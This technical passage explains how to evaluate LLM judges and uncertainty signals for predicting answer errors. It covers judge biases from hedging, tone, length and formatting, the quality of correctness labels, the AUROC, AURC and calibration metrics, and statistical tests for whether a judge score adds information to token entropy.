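A judge may also mark down a correct answer for sounding unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions. The judges saw the reference answer, so they didn't need to rely on the writer's confidence. The table shows the results for answers written by GPT-4.

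| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |

In a smaller test, human judges were about equally accurate with and without hedges (87.0% and 87.3%). GPT-4 Turbo also showed little bias, so the penalty wasn't universal even among models of that period.

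The effect of hedging on error prediction depends on which answers are hedged. For Llama-3-8B, the verdict has an AUROC of 0.71 if no answers are hedged and 0.68 if all are. It falls to 0.47, worse than guessing, if only the correct answers are hedged, and rises to 0.91 if only the wrong ones are. A model that hedges mainly when it is wrong would therefore make its judge seem better at detecting errors, although the judge would only be responding to uncertainty the model had already stated.

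Tone has a large effect on the newest judges. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the five judges from 2026 chose it less often, by 55 to 77 percentage points, though the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Formatting also affects verdicts. Soumik showed judges the same content with and without markdown features such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

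### Which distortions damage the ranking

In the following invented example, a harsh judge subtracts 0.2 from every score. A length-biased judge adds 0.1 for every 100 words above 200 and subtracts 0.1 for every 100 words below 200.

| Correctness label | Words | Original score | Harsh judge | Length-biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| correct | 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
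| correct | 200 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| wrong | 400 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| wrong | 200 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Average score** | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **AUROC** | | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The original scores average 0.6, which matches the three correct answers out of five. The harsh judge ranks the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged, but its scores average 0.4, so it is badly calibrated. A threshold of 0.55 accepts all three correct answers under the original scores but only one under the harsh judge's. As with uniform leniency, moving the threshold fixes this only if the scores don't reach the ends of the scale. If the judge is harsh enough to give many answers the lowest score, those answers are tied and no threshold can separate them.

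The length-biased judge still averages 0.6, so you can't tell from its average that it now ranks the long wrong answer above two correct ones. No single threshold or constant can fix that ranking. If the wrong answers had been short, the same bias would have improved the ranking, but the improvement would have come from length, which a program can count without a judge.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured this kind of distortion in reward models, which are trained to score a single answer. On elementary mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, had the opposite bias, at 49.5% when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

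### How to check a judge

A developer can test a judge by changing one attribute of an answer while keeping its content fixed, then measuring how the score changes. The test needs both correct and wrong answers, with correctness labels that don't share the judge's length bias. A model rewrites each answer to add one feature at a time, such as padding, a hedge or markdown, and a person or program should check that the final answer hasn't changed. If the model that wrote the answers also rewrites them, self-preference won't distort the comparison.

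Some verdicts change even when the judge sees the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt a second time and subtract the number of verdicts that change on the repeat. If padding changes 26 verdicts in 100 and a repeat changes 10, the excess is 16. The true effect may be slightly larger, because a random change sometimes cancels one caused by padding. For P(True), the developer can compare the average change in the score after padding with the average size of its change, up or down, on a repeat.

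Lukassen and colleagues used a harmless note, "software engineer", as a control. They found that a note about an assistant's identity, such as "refugee", changed no more verdicts than the control did, so the effect came from adding any note at all.

A test should alter the answers where the change could make the judge less accurate. Padding only the weaker answers would have made the 2026 judges seem almost unaffected by length. For single answers, the developer can compute the AUROC with only the correct answers padded, then with only the wrong ones padded, and compare both with the original. If padding doesn't affect the judge, all three AUROCs should be nearly the same.

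## How well each signal predicts errors by itself

Comparisons of judge scores with token probabilities depend on good correctness labels, as tests for length bias do, because the AUROC only measures how well a signal agrees with those labels.

### Where correctness labels come from

The grading method that takes the least computation is exact match, in which a program checks whether the answer is identical to a reference. It marks "37 women competed" as wrong if the reference is "37", so *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* also accepts an answer that contains a short reference as a complete word. But that rule would accept the wrong answer "Norway, just ahead of Kazakhstan" when the reference is "Kazakhstan".

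A developer can check computer code by running it against a set of tests. The wording no longer matters, but a program that crashes on an empty list will pass if no test includes an empty list.

People can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but they don't always agree on which answers are correct. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had two people grade the same short answers. The graders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

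Most researchers now use a language model or a simple program, rather than people, to label answers. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to early 2026. The labels came from a language model in 26 papers, from word overlap with a reference in 19, from exact or near-exact matching in 14, and from people in only 6. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 checked those labels against human judgements.

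The choice of labels can change the results considerably. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) labelled the same answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Word overlap marked 25.9% as correct, and a small Llama model marked 54.6%. The same uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.571 with the first set of labels and 0.599 with the second. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people corrected 28 of 240 labels from a benchmark of hallucinated answers. With the original labels, Jev had a better Brier score than GPT-6 (0.176 against 0.245) and a lower calibration error. When the judges' unchanged scores were compared with the corrected labels, GPT-6 did better on both measures.

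### Random and systematic label errors

Random label errors make every signal look weaker but don't favour any of them. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled correct really are correct, and a share b of those labelled wrong really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the signal, a derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

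measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to score 0.78, and one with 0.65 appears to score 0.62. The order is the same, but the better signal loses 0.07 and the weaker one 0.03. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives the same shrinkage towards 0.5. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) adds that the same number of errors can distort the results much more if they fall on particular answers instead of at random.

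Sequence probability can seem to detect errors when both it and the correctness label depend on answer length. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap measure, gives this answer 0.29 because only one of its six words matches, so the usual threshold of 0.5 labels it wrong. Longer answers also tend to have lower sequence probability, so the signal seems to have detected an error even though the answer is correct.

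Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven kinds of correctness label, on four question sets and four models. Counting an answer's tokens or characters predicted the labelled errors about as well as several uncertainty scores when the labels were based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from model judges. Four annotators each graded the same 450 answers, and the model judges' labels matched their grades more closely than the other labels did.

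If the same model, or a close relative, both labels answers as correct or wrong and provides the judge score, the label and the score can share the same mistake. Suppose the correct distance is 5 miles and the answer is 5 kilometres. A model that overlooks units may accept the answer both as labeller and as judge, so the wrong answer counts as a correct one that the judge rightly scored high. Token entropy doesn't benefit from these shared mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that they could inflate a signal's measured performance, although they expect the effect to be limited because such labelling errors are fairly rare. Using a labeller from another model family reduces the risk.

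An automated labeller that usually agrees with people can still distort the comparison between signals. Ilia and Aziz grouped automated labellers by their F1 score against human labels. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted, and a perfect score is 1. Labellers with similar F1 scores often ranked the signals differently.

The weakest labellers could reverse the ranking of two signals. For Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best of seven signals under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.79, and entropy over whole sampled answers was the worst, with 0.52. Under labels from labellers with an F1 below 0.3, the AUROC of P(True) fell to 0.42 on average and that of entropy rose to 0.62. Labellers with an F1 above 0.7 lowered the AUROC of P(True) by only 0.06.

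Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether the signals rank in the same order with the labeller's labels as with human labels. To do this, the developer has people grade a sample of answers and computes the AUROC of each signal with both sets of labels.

### Measuring errors among the answers a system keeps

The AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, but a system that answers only the questions it is most confident about depends mainly on the top of the ranking. The risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage for such a system. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong.

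Here are ten invented answers in order of confidence.

| Confidence | Correctness label | Coverage | Error rate among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.90 | correct | 40% | 25% |
| 0.84 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.60 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
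| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The error rate is 20% at 50% coverage and 25% at 80% coverage. A developer who can tolerate an error rate of 20% can keep six answers, but only two if the limit is 10%. Most of that difference comes from the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.93.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the ten error rates in the last column, which is 0.22 here. Lower is better. Sorting all six correct answers ahead of the four wrong ones would give 0.11, and a random order would give 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. The AUROC for this example is 19/24, or 0.79.

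Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also improves when the model makes fewer errors. Two signals computed on different sets of answers can therefore have different AURCs even if they rank answers equally well.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy within groups of similar confidence. Three groups are enough here:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
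|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| below 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Weighting each gap by the number of answers gives (5 × 0.12 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.25) / 10, or 0.11. Researchers usually use ten groups or more, and the result depends somewhat on where they draw the boundaries. The Brier score, which is calculated without groups, is 0.17 here, and about half of that comes from the wrong answer scored 0.93.

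A developer can often improve calibration without improving how the answers are ranked. In the study of questions about tables, a simple correction called Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence from 0.315 to 0.029. The AUROC stayed at 0.518 because the correction kept the answers in the same order. Adding features such as table size and question complexity raised the AUROC to 0.619, but those features add new information about the question.

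### Older models judging their own answers

Bouchard and Chauhan compared judge scores with token probabilities and with agreement between sampled answers. They used 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, two each of arithmetic word problems, multiple-choice questions and factual questions with free-text answers. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each wrote one answer to every question, plus 15 more to measure agreement. Token probabilities were available only for Gemini.

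For Gemini's answers, the token-probability and sampling scores generally beat the judges. The widest reported gap was on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where the best sampling score, a version of semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.88. The self-judge, the better of the two judges tested, had 0.51. Keeping only answers with a high judge score barely improved accuracy on four of the benchmarks, but keeping only answers with a sampling score above 0.6 raised accuracy on the factual questions of NQ-Open from 28% to 63%.

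The table shows the best F1 score for each kind of signal on Gemini's answers, with the threshold chosen on separate data.

| Benchmark | Sampling | Token probability | Judge | Tuned weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
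| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The judges came last on every benchmark. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, since Bouchard and Chauhan had six sampling scores to choose the best from, and only two token-probability scores and two judges. But the gap on SVAMP is too large for this to explain.

The judge prompt may explain part of that gap, because it only let the model pick one of three options, which kept it from writing out the calculation and produced many ties. P(True) from the same models might have done better, but Bouchard and Chauhan did not test it.

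The last column of the table is a weighted average of the signals, with weights tuned on one set of labelled answers and tested on another. When tuned for AUROC, it ranked first or second on four of the six benchmarks. In the table, it clearly beats its best component only on GSM8K. It mainly protected against choosing the wrong signal, since the best one varied between benchmarks. For example, minimum token probability did very well on NQ-Open but poorly on GSM8K. The average combined many signals, so its success doesn't show whether the judge scores contributed anything.

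### P(True) on science questions and misconceptions

P(True) did much better in experiments by Phalod, but only for some models and questions. Phalod tested five open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. For each question, Phalod took the option whose text had the highest log-probability as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one.

The summed likelihood baseline scores an option by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the length-normalized likelihood baseline averages them. Both then turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax over the options and use the highest probability as the model's confidence. For example, if two four-token options have total log-probabilities of −8 and −12, the first gets a confidence of 0.98 from the sums but 0.73 from the averages.

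The table shows the AUROCs.

| Model | ARC: P(True) | ARC: length-normalized | ARC: summed | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: length-normalized | TruthfulQA: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
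| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) predicted errors much better than length-normalized likelihood for three models. Its lead for Qwen-7B was 0.331 (95% confidence interval 0.293 to 0.369). On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood predicted errors better than P(True) for every model. TinyLlama's P(True) scored well below 0.5 there, meaning it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

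The comparison with summed likelihood has a flaw. Phalod tested P(True) and length-normalized likelihood on the same answers, which were chosen using length-normalized likelihood, but tested summed likelihood on answers chosen using summed likelihood, with the labels for those answers. The difference between 0.667 and 0.742 on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect the choice of answers as well as the quality of the signal.

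On ARC-Challenge, the published figures show that Qwen-7B's answers were more accurate when selected by summed likelihood than with length normalization. At 80% coverage, 23.5% of the kept answers were wrong, which is 18.8% of all answers. If the other 20% were all wrong too, the overall error rate would be 38.8%, compared with 39.8% for length normalization. The same calculation gives summed likelihood a smaller advantage for Qwen-1.5B and Phi-2.

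This helps explain why the measures disagree. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had the better AUROC, but summed likelihood had the better AURC (0.233 against 0.275, where lower is better). AURC also rewards more accurate answers. For Qwen-7B, P(True) had the lower error at 50% coverage (12.1% against 14.8%), but summed likelihood had the lower error at 80% coverage (23.5% against 27.1%).

Phalod's method of selecting answers may also have made errors unusually easy for P(True) to detect. Length normalization can select an option that the model would judge wrong if asked directly. A model that writes its own answer is less likely to produce one that it would immediately judge wrong.

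Phalod also tried the entropy of the probabilities over the options, which had an AUROC of 0.515 for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge and 0.531 on TruthfulQA. Phalod calculated this entropy from the weak length-normalized scores, and it measures uncertainty between fixed options, so these results are little evidence of how well the token entropy of a written answer predicts errors. Phalod compared all these signals but did not combine them.

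### Short answers with human labels

Ilia and Aziz tested every signal on the same answers, which people had graded. This avoided the problems of different sets of answers and faulty labels. Four models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. The table gives the best of the seven signals and its AUROC. Sampling agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that don't contradict the answer being scored.

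| Model | TriviaQA | AmbigQA, clear questions | AmbigQA, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stated confidence, 0.92 | stated confidence, 0.78 | P(True), 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sampling agreement, 0.82 | P(True), 0.84 | P(True), 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | sequence probability, 0.88 | length-normalized probability, 0.79 | stated confidence, 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | sampling agreement, 0.73 | length-normalized probability, 0.66 | sampling agreement, 0.71 |

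P(True) or stated confidence predicted errors best in five of the six tests with the two larger models, but in only one of the six with the smaller models. For the smallest model on TriviaQA, P(True) did no better than chance (0.49). Entropy over whole sampled answers was the worst predictor in nine of the twelve tests. It is sensitive to wording and describes the question more than the particular answer.

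Each test had only 100 answers, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. But the results show that a model's own assessment can predict errors better than token probabilities on freely written answers, including when the labels didn't come from a model.

### Questions about tables

On questions about Wikipedia tables, P(True) was close to guessing for all three models tested. Agreement between answers worked much better in the same study. For Llama-3.3-70B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.752 for agreement between five sampled answers and 0.737 for agreement between answers when the same table was given in four file formats.

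Part of that gap may arise because the two methods judged different answers. The majority answer of the five samples was correct 80.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the answers that P(True) scored. TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, gives a cleaner comparison because GPT-4o-mini's accuracy there was about 27% with either method. Sampling agreement still did better, at 0.828 compared with 0.699 for P(True).

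P(True) scores on TableBench varied widely between models, from 0.423 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.768 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, P(True) did better than stated confidence, which scored 0.723. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* has no token-probability baseline, so its poor results for P(True) don't show that entropy would have done better.

### Reasoning models

Long reasoning makes errors harder to predict with any of these signals. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 solutions from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The test questions covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. All the methods in the table except stated confidence are classifiers trained on labelled answers to other sets of questions.

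| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Classifier using statistics of the token logits | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Classifier using hidden states | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Classifier reading the text of the solution | 0.672 | 0.160 |

Token-level uncertainty predicted errors better than stated confidence, but only the token-level predictor was trained, which gave it an advantage. The gap of 0.036 is also small compared with the variation between models. The best classifier used only the text, so an outside model can get useful information from the reasoning without access to the model that wrote it.

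Several choices may have lowered all the scores. The classifiers faced unfamiliar question sets, which also hurt the attention-based method of Ostmeier and colleagues. Khanmohammadi and colleagues removed about 6.5% of the outputs, mainly because they were empty or endlessly repetitive, and those failures would have been easy to detect. GPT-5-nano graded the open-ended answers, so random grading errors could have pulled the AUROCs towards 0.5. The benchmark doesn't include P(True), and it leaves out sampling because generating several long solutions per question takes too much compute.

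### Why the results conflict

P(True) had AUROCs from 0.36 to 0.89 in these studies. The task accounts for some of this range, since Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.886 on ARC-Challenge and 0.667 on TruthfulQA with the same prompt. When a model checks its answer, it may be more likely to catch a slip on a science question than a misconception it learned in training. Phalod cautions that the benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is unproven.

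The model matters at least as much. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) rose from 0.765 with Qwen-1.5B to 0.886 with Qwen-7B, while length-normalized likelihood stayed at about 0.56. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen-7B but scored only 0.463, so size alone doesn't ensure a good score. Bouchard and Chauhan used older models, but that can't fully explain their poor judge scores, because newer and stronger models also did badly on tables.

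When two signals score similarly, the prompt used for P(True) can change which one scores higher. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B's P(True) scored 0.620 with the audit prompt and 0.548 with the default one, while length-normalized likelihood scored 0.611. The study of tables asked for P(True) in a follow-up turn, and Bouchard and Chauhan asked for it in a new conversation. Neither tested the effect of that choice.

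The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. For Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, P(True) beat length-normalized likelihood by 0.074 but trailed summed likelihood by 0.075. Much of P(True)'s success on ARC-Challenge came against a baseline little better than guessing. None of these studies compares P(True) with the mean token entropy of freely written answers. The closest evidence is the test by Ilia and Aziz, where whether P(True) beat sequence probability depended on the model and the questions.

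## How to test whether the judge score adds information to entropy

The AUROC of each signal alone doesn't show how well the two predict errors together. In this invented example, two judges check the same 1,000 answers, half with low token entropy and half with high.

| Token entropy | Verdict | Judge A: answers | Judge A: share correct | Judge B: answers | Judge B: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
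| low | accepted | 400 | 90% | 250 | 96% |
| low | rejected | 100 | 90% | 250 | 84% |
| high | accepted | 100 | 50% | 250 | 68% |
| high | rejected | 400 | 50% | 250 | 32% |

Judges A and B predict errors equally well on their own. Each accepts 500 answers, of which 82% are correct, and rejects 500, of which 58% are correct, so each has an AUROC of 0.64. Entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.74. Judge A adds nothing to entropy, because whether it accepts or rejects them, low-entropy answers are correct 90% of the time and high-entropy answers 50% of the time. In both entropy groups, the answers Judge B accepts are correct more often than those it rejects, and combining its verdict with entropy raises the AUROC to 0.81.

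Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new blood test improves a diagnosis based on existing tests. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) states that a new predictor adds information only if it is associated with the outcome conditional on the existing predictors. A judge score must therefore help separate correct from wrong answers that have the same entropy.

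### A formula for two signals

If both signals are normally distributed, and their standard deviations and correlation are the same among correct and wrong answers, a short formula gives the AUROC of their best combination. The formula uses negative entropy, so that higher values of both signals mean more confidence. Let d₁ be the average negative entropy of correct answers minus that of wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation within either group. Let d₂ be the same measure for the judge score, and let ρ be the correlation between the two signals within either group.

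A single signal with a difference of d has

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The difference between the scores of a random correct answer and a random wrong one has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, hence the √2. The best combination of two signals has

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and its AUROC is again Φ(d / √2). Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, use this model to study pairs of medical markers. Rearranging the formula shows what the judge contributes:

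d² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The judge score's correlation with entropy would alone produce a difference of ρd₁ in the score between correct and wrong answers. Only the remainder, d₂ − ρd₁, is new information. Dividing its square by 1 − ρ², the share of the judge score's variance that entropy doesn't explain, puts it on the same scale as d₁².

Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.76 and the judge score has an AUROC of 0.70. Then d₁ is 1.00 and d₂ is 0.74. The table shows the best combination at different correlations, with the weight of the judge score when entropy has a weight of 1.

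| Correlation within each group (ρ) | Weight of the judge score | AUROC of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | −0.70 | 0.80 |

The judge score adds no information to entropy when ρ equals d₂/d₁, here about 0.74, even though it predicts errors fairly well by itself. In that case, its correlation with entropy fully explains the difference between its scores for correct and wrong answers.

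Beyond that point the AUROC rises again, but the judge's weight is negative. At a correlation of 0.9, the judge score is nearly a copy of the entropy signal, with the same random variation but a smaller difference between correct and wrong answers. If the judge score is high for a given entropy, the entropy signal is probably high partly by chance, so the best combination lowers the estimate. A plain average of the two standardized signals weights them equally and has an AUROC of 0.74 at this correlation, which is worse than entropy alone.

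### Weak signals that help

The same formula shows that a signal that can't predict errors by itself may still be useful. If d₂ is 0 and ρ is 0.6, the best combination has an AUROC of 0.81, the same as combining entropy with an uncorrelated judge whose AUROC is 0.70. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) traces this observation to the psychologist P. Horst, who in 1941 called such variables suppressors because they remove irrelevant variation from other predictors. The number of ways to phrase an answer could be a suppressor for entropy. It may be unrelated to correctness, but subtracting its effect from entropy would leave a better measure of the model's uncertainty about the facts.

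Choosing signals by their individual AUROCs can therefore miss the best pair. Bansal and Pepe simulated 110 medical markers, then searched for good pairs using data on 500 people. Among the ten markers that did best individually, the best pair had an AUROC of 0.771. A search of all pairs found one with an AUROC of 0.940. This pair combined a marker with an AUROC of 0.7 and one that was nearly or completely useless by itself but had a correlation of 0.95 with the first.

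Correlations that high are unusual, and they were built into the simulation. *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction* (Pinsky and Zhu, 2011) gives a more practical rule, based on a similar model. A marker that is positively correlated with the main one is unlikely to add much, even if it predicts the disease well, while a negatively correlated marker always adds something. Their work began with a study in which 27 extra markers for ovarian cancer, many of them good predictors on their own, barely improved on the main one. A self-judge score and token entropy come from the same model, so they are more likely to be positively correlated than negatively.

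A second signal can add less than expected even when it is uncorrelated with the first. Bansal and Pepe use the example of CA-125, a blood marker with an AUROC of about 0.70 for ovarian cancer two years before symptoms. At a threshold that gives 5% of healthy women a false alarm, CA-125 detects 18.3% of the cancers. Adding an uncorrelated marker with an AUROC of 0.60 would raise this to 20.6%, and adding one as good as CA-125 would raise it to 27.6%.

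### Measuring the correlation

Developers have to measure ρ separately among correct and wrong answers, because two signals that both predict correctness will correlate in the pooled data even if they are unrelated within each group. *Predictive modeling of schizophrenia from genomic data* shows this with simulated pairs of independent gene variants that both raised the risk of disease. Each pair's correlation was about zero among the sick and among the healthy, but positive when the two groups were combined. For the entropy and judge signals above, a within-group correlation of 0 becomes 0.16 in the pooled data if half the answers are correct.

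Gabriel and Wang's results allow a rough check of the formula. They report average AUROCs of 0.820 for first-token confidence and 0.793 for semantic agreement, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two. If that is the pooled correlation and half the answers were correct, the correlation is about 0.55 within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. The formula then gives a combined AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.841 from their regression.

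The formula is less reliable when the signals aren't close to normal. It still holds if an order-preserving transformation makes them normal, since this leaves the AUROC unchanged, but no such transformation exists for a True/False verdict. The correlation may also differ between correct and wrong answers, and then a weighted sum of the two signals may miss much of the information. In one of Bansal and Pepe's simulations, the best possible AUROC was 0.898, but a logistic regression that also included the product of the two markers could reach only 0.802, even with unlimited data. The formula is useful for planning a test, but the test itself needs real answers labelled correct or wrong.

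### Fitting two models

The test compares two logistic regressions that predict whether an answer is correct. The base model uses only entropy features x₁ to x_k, such as the mean, maximum and sum of token entropy:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The full model has one more term, c × J, where J is the judge score. The models are nested because the base model is the full model with c set to 0. For P(True), the difference ln A − ln B described earlier is often a better J than the probability itself, which tends to bunch near 0 and 1.

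The developer first splits the questions at random into a training set and a test set, keeping all answers to a question in the same set. The developer then fits both models' coefficients on the training set and applies the models unchanged to the test set.

The changes in AUROC and log loss show how much the judge score helps there. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a wrong answer, if the base model gave a 70% chance of being correct, q is 0.3 and the loss is 1.20. If the full model gave a 40% chance, q is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. Log loss can improve even when the ranking of the answers stays the same, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

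A bootstrap shows how much of the gain could be due to chance. From a test set of 500 questions, the program draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes both gains on this sample and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each gain form its 95% confidence interval. These intervals apply to the two frozen models. To include the uncertainty from training, the program also has to resample the training questions and refit both models each time.

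A small gain in AUROC doesn't necessarily mean the judge's signal is weak. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that even a statistically significant marker may barely raise the AUROC if the existing predictors already do well. For example, adding a judge score that has an AUROC of 0.70 and is uncorrelated with entropy raises the AUROC by 0.05 if entropy alone reaches 0.76, but by less than 0.01 if entropy alone reaches 0.95.

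### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test asks whether the judge's coefficient c is really different from 0. The likelihood of a model is the product of the probabilities it gave to all the observed labels. The full model always fits its training data at least as well as the base model, so the question is whether it fits better than chance would explain. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × (ln L_full − ln L_base)

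where L is the likelihood. If the judge score adds nothing, LR follows approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. With one added coefficient, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) equals twice the number of answers times the drop in average log loss on the training data. Adding Judge B's verdicts from the first table lowers the log loss from 0.509 to 0.465, so LR is about 2 × 1,000 × 0.044, or 88. Adding Judge A's verdicts leaves the log loss unchanged, so LR is 0.

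A significant result doesn't mean that the gain is large. A drop of 0.001 in mean log loss gives an LR of 2 with 1,000 answers, which is not significant, and 20 with 10,000 answers, which is highly significant. Whether the judge is worth the extra call depends on the size of the gain in the test set.

The test can also give too many false positives when data are scarce. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) simulated adding a useless marker to 15 existing ones. With 90 patients, the likelihood-ratio test gave a significant result for the useless marker 10.3% of the time instead of 5%. With 960 patients, the rate was 5.5%. A developer with few labelled answers should therefore use few entropy features.

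The number of wrong answers in the data also matters. *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (Pepe, Kerr and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations in which a marker with an AUROC of about 0.60 was added to an uncorrelated marker with an AUROC of 0.70. The Wald test detected the new marker's contribution in 39% of trials with 50 sick and 50 healthy people, and in 91% of trials with 100 sick and 900 healthy people. This test divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error and usually gives results close to those of the likelihood-ratio test.

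### Unique explained variance

McFadden's R² turns log loss into a share of explained variation:

R² = 1 − (log loss of the model / log loss of a constant prediction)

The constant prediction for every answer is the overall share of correct answers. The judge's unique contribution is the R² of the full model minus that of the base model. Entropy's unique contribution is the R² of the full model minus that of a model using only the judge score. The rest of the full model's R² is shared between the judge score and entropy.

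In the first table, entropy alone has an R² of 0.167, and each judge alone has 0.057. Adding Judge A to entropy leaves the R² at 0.167, so Judge A's unique contribution is 0 and everything it explains is shared with entropy. Adding Judge B instead raises the R² to 0.238, a unique contribution of 0.072. This is more than the 0.057 Judge B explains alone, so the shared part is slightly negative. That can happen when each signal makes the other more informative, as with suppressor variables.

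*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses this method to separate the contributions of stated confidence and token probabilities. Unlike an AUROC comparison, the method shows how much the signals overlap. But R² computed on the training data tends to be too high, especially for models with more features, so the comparison should also use separate test data.

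### Conditional mutual information

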